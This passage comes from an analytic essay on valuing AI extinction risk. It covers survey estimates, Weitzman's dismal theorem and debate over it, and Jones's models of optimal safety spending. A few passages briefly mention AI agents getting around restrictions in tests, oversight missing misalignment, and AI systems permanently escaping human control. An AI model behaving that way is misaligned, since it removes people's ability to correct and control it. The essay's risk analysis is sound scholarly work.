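Estimates differ partly because the questions differ. The panel's question excludes a takeover that leaves people alive, while the 2023 survey's question includes it, so two researchers who agree completely about the future could give different probabilities. The panel's 2050 deadline also covers a much shorter period than 100 years.

Wording affects the answers even when it logically should not. Extinction because humans cannot control AI is one form of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the researchers in 2023 gave a median of 10 percent for the narrower event and 5 percent for the broader one, with no deadline for either. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual made the mistake, but a gap that size is a good reason to distrust small differences between surveys. Published summaries can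 add errors too. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented one panel result as a 23 percent probability of "rapid" AI progress. It corrected its report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post about the panel, pointed out that the experts had been asked what share of the panel would later choose that description, not how probable it was.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. The tournament asked everyone the same questions and paid people to explain their forecasts and persuade each other, but their estimates still converged very little, and the gap was widest on AI. Superforecasters tend to start from how often such catastrophes have happened before, and no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Many AI experts start from what they expect AI systems to be able to do.

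Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk may therefore partly reflect a mistaken expectation of slow progress. Company leaders could still be badly wrong about catastrophe, because predicting when a system will be able to do a job is different from predicting whether people will keep control of it.

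Nobody can score forecasts of extinction, because if it happened no one would be left to do the scoring. The institute now also publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that it is not yet clear how far this success extends to other kinds. One of the open cases is the conditional forecast, which estimates how much one event would change the chance of another. Cost-benefit analysis of a safety policy needs this kind of forecast.

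### Why only the average p counts

Uncertainty itself is a large part of the problem for climate, but not for a one-time risk of extinction, even when estimates of the probability range from 0.4 to 25 percent.

Warming can be mild or severe, and damage usually rises faster than temperature. If damage equals the square of the warming, then warming that is certain to be 3°C does 9 units of damage. If warming is equally likely to be 1°C or 5°C, the average is still 3°C, but the expected damage is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 units. An analyst who uses only the average temperature would therefore underestimate expected damage by 4 units.

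Extinction either happens or does not. Suppose the future is worth 100 units if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't. With a known p, expected welfare is

100 × (1 − p)

which is a straight line in p. At a sure 5 percent it comes to 95. Now suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 9.9 percent. Expected welfare is 99.9 in the lucky case and 90.1 in the unlucky one, and the average is again 95. A policy that halves the risk is also worth the same 2.5 units either way. However wide the uncertainty, it drops out once the analyst has the average. (This holds for a risk that people face once. With a hazard that recurs every year for centuries, uncertainty about the yearly rate does change the result.)

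The calculation therefore needs the mean, but surveys usually headline the median. In the 2023 survey, the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years was 14 percent and the median was 5 percent, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. An analyst who trusted every respondent equally would have to use the mean. Equal trust is a strong assumption, however, and the argument between Nordhaus and Weitzman applies here too. If the researchers had independent evidence, the analyst should combine it, and a few extreme answers would carry little weight. But they have mostly read the same papers and watched the same systems, so it would also be a mistake to treat their answers as thousands of separate measurements.

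### When the spread matters again

Many possible AI disasters would leave survivors, and the losses from these could vary widely in size. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The superforecasters' medians were 9 and 1 percent. Both groups evidently thought most catastrophes would leave survivors. For disasters short of extinction, as for warming, an analyst needs to estimate the probabilities of losses of different sizes.

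The list of disasters may also be incomplete. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main obstacle to estimating AI risk. Climate scientists know which quantities to track, such as temperature, sea level and species extinctions. With AI, many possible harms have not happened and nobody has thought of them, so an analyst who adds up the risks of known scenarios will leave them out.

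Carpenter and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from insurance. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. For AI, one team would keep writing similarly detailed scenarios while a separate group of underwriters estimated their probabilities and losses. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to identify harms nobody had imagined. They also expect it to restrain exaggerated fears, since a vague fear can look less likely once somebody has to spell out each step. The underwriters' probabilities would still be guesses, so the method is probably better at finding overlooked disasters than at estimating how likely they are.

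In the last case, society can learn more before deciding. Suppose a safety measure costs 2 units and removes the whole extinction risk. If p is known to be 5 percent, the measure is worth buying, welfare comes to 98, and further research has no value because no finding could change the decision. Now suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 9.9 percent. Without research, the analyst would still buy the measure and get 98. But a test that revealed the true p would let society skip the measure in the safe case, for 99.9, and buy it in the dangerous case, for 98. The average is 98.95, so the test is worth 0.95 units, almost half the cost of the measure.

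That assumes the answer comes before any of the risk does. If the only way to learn is to build the system and watch it, some of the risk arrives first. If a tenth of it does, the loss in the dangerous case grows by 0.99 units, and the gain from waiting falls to about 0.45. Once roughly a fifth of the risk comes before the answer, waiting is worse than taking the measure at once. Weitzman raised the same doubt about climate, where the oceans respond so slowly that proof of high climate sensitivity might come too late to change course. With AI, both the delay and the time left to act could be much shorter.

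### Physics, a record, and opinion

For the middle of the distribution, climate economists can draw on physics and a long record, whereas estimates of AI risk rest only on opinion. The 1.2°C of warming expected from doubling carbon dioxide, before feedbacks, comes from well-understood physics, and ice cores preserve hundreds of thousands of years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Nordhaus used a 400,000-year Antarctic core to argue that climate sensitivity could not be much above 12°C.

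Weitzman fitted curves to estimate the probability of warming above 4.5°C, and called the exercise "little more than conjectural speculation". Physics can estimate only the temperature, so an economist still has to guess how many people could live through such extreme warming. The version of DICE that Weitzman examined puts the loss from 10°C of warming at 19 percent of output, using a formula that Nordhaus never intended for such temperatures. So the estimates for a climate catastrophe that ends civilisation, which is the fair comparison for AI extinction, also rest largely on opinion.

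Estimates of AI risk can draw on some evidence besides opinion. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence. Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, and even if the yearly risk were 5 percent, there would have been an 81 percent chance of no catastrophe in that time. By the usual 95 percent standard, we can rule out only yearly risks above about 53 percent. Smaller incidents are more informative. When AI agents get around restrictions in tests or on real systems, investigators can count how often it happens, under what conditions and whether monitoring catches it. They cannot count how often such a failure grows into a catastrophe, because that has never happened, so estimating it requires a model that nobody has tested.

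Evaluations are most useful for showing what a system cannot yet do. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND study in which researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, which was good evidence that the models of the time posed a low risk. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon, or another way to use the model that the test did not cover.

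METR, which evaluates AI systems, reached a similar position in October 2026 in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

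This kind of reassurance becomes outdated as the models improve. Climate sensitivity has barely changed since 1979, so four decades of studies could all help estimate the same number. An evaluation of an AI model applies to that model, and its developer usually releases a stronger one within months. An analyst can reasonably use evaluations to set a low p for the next year. But for the decades in which most of the loss would fall, p still comes mainly from the surveys and forecasts, and raising it from 0.4 to 14 percent multiplies the estimated benefit of any safety measure by 35.

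## Put a value on catastrophe: Weitzman's dismal theorem and its critics

To calculate the expected loss from extinction, an analyst needs only its probability, p, and the value of what would be lost. Climate catastrophes range from a bad century for farming to the collapse of civilisation, so an economist has to add up the possible losses, each weighted by its probability. Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that this sum can grow without limit.

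### How the expected loss becomes infinite

Weitzman used a model with two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption per head is 1 today and c in the future, after climate damage. He asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. With the usual utility formula, an extra unit does c^(−η) times as much good then as now, so people should give up the average of c^(−η) over all possible outcomes, reduced a little for pure time preference. The examples below leave out that reduction.

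Suppose η = 2. If people in the future are certain to be seven times as rich as we are, a guaranteed dollar for them is worth 1/49 of a dollar today, or about 2 cents. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a disaster leaves them with a tenth of today's consumption. In that case an extra dollar would do 100 times as much good as it does today, and 1 percent of 100 is $1. The small chance of disaster therefore raises the value of the guaranteed dollar from 2 cents to about $1.02.

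Weitzman then made growth uncertain. Suppose the logarithm of c follows a bell curve centred on zero growth, with standard deviation s. The average of c^(−2) works out as

e^(2s²)

which is finite for every s but rises extremely fast. Nobody knows s, however. Economists have to infer it from a limited number of studies, and limited evidence can make a large s improbable without ruling it out. In Weitzman's set-up the probability of a large s falls as a power of s, and the power rises with the amount of evidence. The table assumes that it falls as 1/s^10.

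| s | Consumption left after a fall of one standard deviation | Average of c^(−2) | Weight on this s, relative to s = 1 | Weight × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 14% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 66 million | 1 in 59,000 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 2% | 79 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 75 million |

The last column falls at first and then grows without bound, so the total over all values of s is infinite. With more studies, the weight might fall as 1/s^50 instead, but the column would still grow without bound, starting at a larger s.

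Averaging many bell curves with different spreads produces a Student-t distribution. It resembles an ordinary bell curve near the middle, but its tails are fat because the probability of an extreme fall in ln c declines only as a power of the size of the fall. The value of an extra dollar rises exponentially with the size of the fall, so its expected value is infinite. Weitzman proved the result for almost any starting shape, including one with hard limits on how bad things can get, as long as people have to learn the scale from data. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) credits Schwarz (1999) with the fat tail and Geweke (2001) with the infinity in special cases. Weitzman combined the two and applied them to climate.

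### A floor under consumption

No society would give up everything it has for one extra unit of consumption in the future. Weitzman therefore set a consumption floor, D, below which people die, and gave death a utility of zero. At η = 2, the utility of any consumption c above the floor is then 1/D − 1/c.

Weitzman tied the floor to λ (lambda), a quantity resembling the VSL that expresses the value of avoiding the catastrophe as a multiple of current consumption per head. At η = 2, λ equals 1/D − 1. He roughly estimated the ordinary VSL at 100 times yearly consumption, and a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption. He thought the value of a whole civilisation would presumably be much higher. A λ of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1 percent.

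With this utility formula, the share of current consumption that people would give up to remove a probability p of death is

pλ / (1 + pλ)

In Weitzman's example, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 percent and λ is 1,000, so the formula gives 83 percent of consumption. With a λ of 100 it gives 33 percent, and with 10,000 it gives 98 percent.

The floor makes every answer finite, and the final theorem describes what happens as λ grows. However many studies economists have, the expected value of a future dollar grows without limit as λ does. But if λ is fixed, enough evidence would eventually make the chance of falling near the floor too small to matter. Weitzman worries that for climate, λ is probably very large and there is little evidence about extremes.

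### Which tails are fat enough

A simpler case shows when the floor matters. Suppose a disaster leaves a fraction x of today's consumption, and x is equally likely to take any value between a floor D and 1. At η = 2, the expected value of an extra dollar after the disaster, relative to a dollar today, is exactly 1/D. That value is 100 with a floor of 1 percent and 1,000 with a floor of 0.1 percent, so it depends entirely on the economist's choice of floor.

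Suppose severe losses are rarer, and the probability density of x is 3x². The expected value of an extra dollar is then 2.97 with a floor of 1 percent, 3.00 with a floor of 0.1 percent, and 3 with no floor.

In the even case, a disaster that leaves a tenth as much consumption is ten times less likely, but an extra dollar after it does 100 times as much good. Each tenfold worsening therefore adds ten times as much to expected marginal utility as the one before. With a density of 3x², each tenfold worsening is a thousand times less likely, so it adds only a tenth as much as the one before. Both cases have fat tails by the usual definition, since the probability of a given fall in consumption declines only as a power of its size. But if the chance of being left with x or less is x^a, expected marginal utility is infinite only when η is at least a. Here η is 2, so it is infinite in the even case,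 where a = 1, and finite in the other, where a = 3.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover a wide range of uncertain situations. In his 2010 draft on tail events, Nordhaus looked for a sufficiently fat tail in economic history, using output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of cases and by more than half in about 1 percent. He estimated the power at 4.2 for all these declines and 2.4 for those above 70 percent. Using a round figure of 3, he concluded that the infinity would appear only at an η of 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally observe.

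That threshold looks too high by one. Nordhaus estimated the slope of the cumulative distribution, which is the a in the rule above, so a power of 3 produces the infinity at η = 3. The value of 2.4, which has a standard error of 0.75, would produce it at η = 2.4. The sum is still finite at η = 2, as Nordhaus said, but the margin is small. The most extreme declines all come from Liberia, which collapsed while the rest of the world economy kept working. A global collapse would be different, and Weitzman's central point was that experience of ordinary disasters is a poor guide to much worse ones.

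Critics also dispute the starting belief about s. Nordhaus points out that most knowledge of climate sensitivity came from physics, not from a sample of observations. Weitzman began with a rule meant to represent ignorance of scale, and Millner notes that another standard rule gives a starting probability that falls exponentially as s rises. In the bell-curve example the expectation would still be infinite, because e^(2s²) grows faster than an exponential falls. To get a finite value, an economist would need to justify something close to a firm upper limit on s.

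### The $10 trillion asteroid

Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the standard formula with η above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so the world should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus considers this absurd and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad instead of infinitely bad, by analogy with the VSL.

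Weitzman's floor does the same thing. If λ is 1,000 and the chance of an impact is 1 in 10 billion, people would give up one ten-millionth of consumption, which is $10 million for a world that consumes $100 trillion a year. The asteroid example is a good objection to the formula without a floor, but once both sides accept a floor, they are arguing about the size of λ.

In his 2009 reply, Weitzman similarly described the infinity as a formal way of saying that fat tails can outweigh everything counted in a cost-benefit analysis that leaves them out. Capping losses or trimming the tail removes the infinity, but the finite answer then depends on the details of the cap.

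In the reply, Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who thinks a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis are equally likely to be right should lean towards the fat-tailed one. Similarly, a homeowner with two equally credible advisers, only one of whom recommends fire insurance, should not decide by flipping a coin. The argument is reasonable when both advisers have some evidence. But without a limit on the losses an adviser may claim, the policymaker would always follow the more alarming adviser, and the asteroid problem would return.

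### Infinite value does not mean infinite spending

Horowitz and Lange, and separately Larry Karp, objected in 2009 that Weitzman had calculated the value of only the first tiny unit sent to the future. In the even case above, with no floor, that first guaranteed unit is worth an infinite amount. But if people set aside an amount a, the future has x + a, and the next unit is worth 1/(a(1 + a)), which is finite. Giving up that unit today lowers welfare by 1/(1 − a)². The gain and the loss are equal when a is 1/3, so the best policy is to save a third of consumption.

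The amount saved hardly depends on the floor, either. It is 32.9 percent with a floor of 1 percent and 33.3 percent with a floor of 0.1 percent, even though the value of the first unit differs tenfold. If people could reliably save consumption for the future, Horowitz and Lange would have solved most of the problem.

Millner replies that nobody can do this reliably for climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a catastrophe remains possible under a wide range of policies. Cutting emissions changes the probabilities and guarantees nothing. Millner supposes that the probability density of a temperature rise T falls as T^(−g), and that damage shrinks consumption in proportion to T^(−γ) at high temperatures. Expected welfare is then finite only if

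g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

In DICE, γ is 2, and Roe and Baker's formula for climate sensitivity gives a g of 2. With these values, the condition fails for any η of 1.5 or more. At η = 2, it holds only if emissions cuts push g above 3. If no policy can do that, willingness to pay is infinite at every level of cuts. With a steeper damage function that Weitzman proposed in 2010, the limit on η falls to 1.15.

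Other critics noted that warming at any given date probably has an upper limit, because a climate with high sensitivity takes longer to reach its final temperature. Millner accepts this, but finds it implausible that people would still have something to consume however hot it became, as the usual damage functions imply. If consumption falls to zero at some temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite when η is 1 or more, even without a fat tail.

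### How much can a dollar be worth?

In the 2011 symposium that also published articles by Weitzman and Nordhaus, Robert Pindyck put a cap on marginal utility. According to Millner, Pindyck found that whether fat-tailed risks are worse than thin-tailed ones then depends on the level of the cap. It can be worth paying more to avoid a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one.

This can happen, for example, in a comparison between the even case, with no floor, and a milder disaster that is certain to leave people with between 20 and 40 percent of today's consumption. If a dollar can never be worth more than 25 times its value today, its expected value is 9 times today's in the even case and 12.5 times today's in the milder but certain disaster. If the cap is 10,000 times, the expected value rises to 199 times today's in the even case but stays at 12.5 times in the other.

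Millner prefers a utility formula in which marginal utility stays finite even for someone with nothing. A parameter ν (nu) acts like a small amount of consumption that everybody always has. With a fat-tailed forecast, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 changes the expected value of a future dollar by a factor of about 100 million. Raising ν further changes it little, so Millner suggests that values above 1 might work well.

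But this stability has an implication about starvation that very few people would accept. At ν = 1 and η = 4, the value Millner uses, a dollar does only 2.4 times as much good for a person with nothing as for a person with today's average consumption.

Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, showed that under common assumptions about risk aversion, the expected value of a future dollar is finite for every possible risk only if marginal utility is finite at zero consumption. They argue that Weitzman's result comes from combining a utility formula with an incompatible probability distribution. They built a simplified version of DICE with random shocks to output and a utility formula that behaves like η = 2 at today's consumption but is capped at lower levels. The best policy was to cut emissions by 9.1 percent in the first decade, whether the shocks followed a bell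 curve or a Student-t distribution. Larger shocks lowered the figure to 8.6 percent, because people saved more to protect themselves.

This is good evidence that fat tails need not make a model unusable, but weaker evidence that they hardly matter for climate policy, because the shocks in the model hit output whatever the temperature. Cutting emissions therefore cannot make them less likely, and saving is the obvious defence.

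Ikefuji and colleagues also tried to determine the value of avoiding a catastrophe by checking whether each version of the model gave believable results. For a disaster that leaves 80 percent of people in extreme poverty, they thought a value of about 100 times current consumption was reasonable, but their preferred version implied 20,000 times. They gave the mismatch little weight because the quantity is so hard to measure, as Weitzman had said of λ.

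The table compares the formulas. Its last column applies each formula to the even case, down to the floor if there is one and to zero otherwise.

| Utility formula | Most that a dollar can be worth, relative to today | Expected value of a dollar in the even case |
|---|---|---|
| Millner, ν = 1 and η = 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Ikefuji and colleagues | 56 | 8.5 |
| Weitzman, floor of 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Weitzman, floor of 0.1% | 1 million | 1,000 |
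| Standard formula at η = 2, no floor | No limit | Infinite |

All but the last of these values are finite, but the largest finite one is about 600 times the smallest. Anyone choosing among the values has to decide how much worse destitution is than ordinary life, and researchers know little about marginal utility even at the incomes of poor Americans.

A cap on utility does help with very remote risks. Millner cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky that, if utility is bounded, outcomes with a small enough probability cannot change which of two policies is better. This is a good reason to ignore an asteroid strike with a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance. It is less useful for AI, where many researchers put the probability of catastrophe at several percent.

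### Who counts when people die

Nordhaus took society's modest spending on asteroid defence as a sign that people would not pay much to avoid remote catastrophes. Millner replies that a cap on each person's utility does not guarantee a cap on society's. If there is no limit to how risk-averse people can be, the losses of the most risk-averse can dominate the total and make it infinite. The few officials who decide on asteroid defence probably don't include such people. But Millner acknowledges that this argument, like Weitzman's, depends on the extreme end of a distribution, and it may be unreasonable to assume that risk aversion has no limit.

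Millner's objection about population is more serious. Weitzman's model uses the utility of an average person and holds population constant. Suppose eight people each have a utility of 10 and a catastrophe kills four of them, leaving the others as well off as before. Average utility is still 10, so the model shows no loss. Total utility, which DICE uses, falls from 80 to 40.

Adding up total utility has its own drawback, because a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would rank above a smaller, happy one. Millner favours subtracting a fixed "critical level" from each person's utility before adding up. With a critical level of 2, the total in the example falls from 64 to 32. According to Millner, this approach reduces the influence of catastrophes on welfare. Survivors' misery counts once for each survivor, and a severe catastrophe leaves fewer of them.

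### Runaway computer systems

Risks other than climate change may also have fat tails. Nordhaus complained that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities. Weitzman called this guilt by association. He thought there were only about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change, and that each might deserve its own analysis.

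Weitzman's list, in both the original paper and the reply, includes biotechnology, pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". Nordhaus's 2010 draft includes "robotic enslavement" among its exotic examples, so both economists were considering something like an AI catastrophe well before anyone modelled one.

Weitzman gave reasons for worrying about climate more than other catastrophes, though he called them perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He compared it with only two other risks. He thought modified crops were unlikely to overrun wild plants because endless genetic mutations have already occurred in nature over millions of years. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids strike, and he put a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries at about 10,000 times more likely. Climate scientists had no such reassurance. In the 800,000 years of the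 ice-core record, carbon dioxide had never risen by more than 25 parts per million in a thousand years, and by 2009 it had risen that much in ten years. The change is also slow to undo, because about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after a century, and about 20 percent after a thousand years.

Weitzman never explained why runaway computers worried him less than climate change, and most of his reasons for worrying about the climate now apply to them. Nobody has ever built machines that outperform people at most mental work, so there is no record of what happens afterward. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is also as high as the climate figures that disturbed Weitzman.

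The comparison is less clear on reversibility. An operator can switch off a data centre in minutes, while nobody can remove a century of carbon dioxide emissions that quickly. But a company cannot recall a model's weights once others have copied them, and an AI system that has permanently escaped human control cannot, by definition, be corrected. On balance, Weitzman's reasons for singling out climate probably apply about as well to AI.

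### What the theorem means for an AI catastrophe

Even so, the infinity does not carry over to extinction. It arises because survivors of a catastrophe might have almost nothing, so an extra dollar would do them enormous good. After an extinction, nobody is left to use the dollar. If λ is finite, the expected loss is finite too. Horowitz and Lange's solution does not work here, because saving consumption for the future does not help if nobody survives to consume it. Spending can help only by lowering p.

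The dependence on λ does carry over. Jones values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. With that figure as λ, Weitzman's formula implies that people should give up 15 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 0.1 percent risk of extinction. The share rises to half with a λ of 1,000 and to 91 percent with a λ of 10,000. For small risks the payment is close to pλ, so a tenfold error in λ distorts it as much as a tenfold error in p.

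Nobody has good evidence on which λ is right for extinction. The choices behind the VSL show what people would pay to protect their own lives, but almost nothing about how much worse it would be if everyone else died too and there could be no later generations. Even for climate change, Weitzman thought the most anyone could hope for was accuracy to within a factor of ten.

AI disasters that leave survivors are closer to Weitzman's original problem. People who had permanently lost control to AI systems might live comfortably or have almost nothing, and there are no data on which is more likely. The floor would therefore matter as much as it does for climate. Weitzman's floor also assumes that nothing is worse than death. If people could survive in conditions worse than death, that floor would understate the loss, and the analyst would need a lower one with even less evidence for it.

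## Work out how much prevention is worth: the AI spending models

Weitzman's formula gives the value of removing a risk completely, but a real safety programme removes only part of it. Each further reduction probably costs more than the last, so an agency also needs to know how much risk an extra dollar removes. Jones built a model around this question in 2025.

### Consumption or safety

In Jones's model, a typical American has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. After a period of perhaps ten years, humanity dies out with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. Otherwise the person lives out a normal life. The best x is the one that maximises

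u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × V

where V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, reduced a little because it comes later.

At the best x, the last dollar does equal good either way. If the person consumes it, it adds the marginal utility of consumption. If it goes on safety, it lowers p slightly, and the gain is that reduction multiplied by V. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

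where s is the share of income that goes on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and the value of remaining life is in years of current consumption.

Jones first puts in numbers meant to be low. If 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01 percent of itself, effectiveness is 0.01. With a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the result is

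0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones's January 2025 draft called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March, the wording was that it "could be optimal".

Jones's full calculation uses a curve showing how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the probability of extinction is 1 percent with no spending, and spending can remove at most half of that. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, reducing the risk to 0.75 percent. With η at 2 and ten years to prepare, the optimal spending in the March draft is 15.8 percent of GDP each year.

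| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
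| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| A future generation as large as today's also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, as the sixth row shows, because a smaller sum then does most of the work.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a starting risk between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Optimal spending is zero when the first dollar spent on safety does less good than a dollar of consumption. In the baseline, Jones estimates that the first dollar returns roughly three times its cost. Any one of these changes is therefore enough to bring spending to zero: a fivefold cut in the share of the risk that spending can remove, a fivefold cut in the effectiveness of spending, or a starting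 risk of 0.1 percent.

The published chapter (2025) keeps the general conclusion. According to its abstract, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on prevention is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. In January 2026 Gilson reported the average as slightly more than 8 percent, and put 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

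### What the baseline buys

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs more than a year and a half of output, or about $136,000 a person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 a person at a VSL of $10 million.

The March draft seems to mix two units. It measures spending in ten-year blocks, so a year's GDP counts as 0.1, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption, as 180 rather than 18. Using ten-year blocks for both divides the benefit of safety spending by ten, and the best policy in the baseline is then to spend nothing. A simpler check gives the same answer. Spending a year's GDP, $86,000 a person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points by assumption, which is worth $25,000 a person. The first dollars work better than the average, but they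 still return only about 40 cents each.

The 1.8 percent is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 a person, and it covers the whole period. Spread over a decade, it comes to 0.18 percent a year. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari reached the same $1,000 by multiplying $100,000 by 0.01, and put two question marks over the step.

After this correction, large spending is justified only if the risk is higher or safety is cheaper. The model multiplies risk by the value of life, so the draft's ten-year answers are right for risks ten times as large. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP is best at a risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent is best at a risk of 5 percent. Many AI researchers give estimates in that range, though usually over a century and for outcomes that include a permanent loss of control. The simulations only consider risks up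 to 2 percent, and a rough recalculation suggests that no spending would be best in about five runs in six. If the risk could be anything up to 10 percent, no spending would be best in about half.

### The price of a percentage point

An analyst can skip most of the model by comparing the cost of lowering extinction risk by one percentage point with the value of the lives saved. For 330 million Americans, a one-point cut saves 3.3 million lives on average, worth $33 trillion at $10 million per life. Jones's baseline assumes that $31 trillion, a year of American GDP, buys a quarter of a point, so a full point costs $124 trillion.

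Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assume a far lower price. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that these would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 points. That is $4 trillion a point, about a thirtieth of Jones's price. Their calculation then has four steps:

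- With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.

The benefits are therefore 1.6 times the costs with inputs chosen to be unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

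Their evidence for the reduction is a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. The claim is easiest to believe for pandemics, because history gives some guide to how often they happen, and most of the money goes to preventing them. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion out of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, so the calculation is not much use to an AI regulator.

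The two prices could both be right, because the first billions should reduce risk much more per dollar than the last trillions. Jones's curve hardly allows for that. Its first dollar removes only about 1.4 times as much risk as the average dollar when a full year's GDP is spent, so the curve rules out cheap early successes by assumption. In the February 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls spending $100 billion a year easy to justify. That spending would total $1 trillion over a decade and pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. An agency can at least discuss whether a particular programme would do that.

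The $33 trillion is also open to dispute. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses US spending on asteroid defence to estimate what the country actually pays to avoid extinction. By this estimate, about $3 billion of spending cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the figure Jones uses for the same horizon. At that value, a percentage point of extinction risk is worth only about $2.5 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's cautious price of $4 trillion would then be too high, though their preferred estimate, $0.8 trillion, would still be worth paying.

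Chevalier offers two explanations for the low spending. People may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be poor at judging tiny probabilities. The second seems more likely to me, or at least more consistent with the polling Chevalier cites, in which only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence.

Governments also have a reason to underspend, since one country's effort to prevent extinction protects every other country, and each can wait for someone else to pay.

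### How much risk to accept for growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) compares growth of 10 percent a year with ordinary growth of 2 percent. The largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting for the faster growth depends mainly on η.

| η | Highest acceptable risk | If AI also halves death rates | If AI makes consumption infinite at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
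| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The "2% or less" in Jones's later slides fits η = 3, but the figure here for η = 2 is more than twice that.

The case of η = 2 is easy to work through. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, or six times yearly consumption. If today's consumption is 1, the utility of a year is then

7 − 1/c

which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. However rich AI makes people, it can add only a sixth to the value of a year. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would deliver much of that sixth eventually anyway.

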